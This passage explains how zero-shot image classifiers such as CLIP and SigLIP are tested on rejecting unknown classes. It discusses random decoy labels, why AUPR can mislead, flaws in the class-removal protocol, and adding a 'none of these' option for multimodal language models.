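Random strings more than halve the errors of ImageBind and LanguageBind, but lower their accuracy by eight or nine points. For CLIP, they mostly catch errors that already had low confidence, which a threshold could have rejected anyway. AUPR can be misleading here because it counts only the correct answers that remain, so it doesn't penalise the loss of accuracy when a model rejects known images. When Miller and colleagues added 2,500 random vectors instead of strings, SigLIP's AUPR rose from 76.2% to 90.1%,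 the highest of any model, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1% because it rejected most of the known images too.

Listing every noun doesn't solve the problem either. When Miller and colleagues gradually added related names from WordNet as possible answers, the models got worse both at naming images and at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The protocol's advantage over most unknown test sets is that the same photographs appear in both runs, so a score can't separate the runs by image style or source. But it assumes that each photograph has only one correct label. ImageNet-1K has both a "sunglass" and a "sunglasses" class, so removing one leaves the other as a correct answer. Many photographs also show several listed objects, so a model may correctly name a keyboard after the evaluator removes "desk". The removed class is often very close to a remaining one, as when the evaluator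 removes "Norfolk terrier" but keeps "Norwich terrier". The protocol therefore tests near unknowns, and its test set is partly contaminated by images that still have a correct label.

An evaluator can adapt the protocol to multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, by adding "none of these" to both lists. The evaluator must score the two runs together because a model that always chose "none of these" would be perfect in the second run but useless in the first. If the model gives no confidence score, the result is a single pair of rates rather than a curve. Changing the option's wording could shift both rates, so the evaluator should choose the wording using validation photographs and keep it fixed for the test, as with a threshold.
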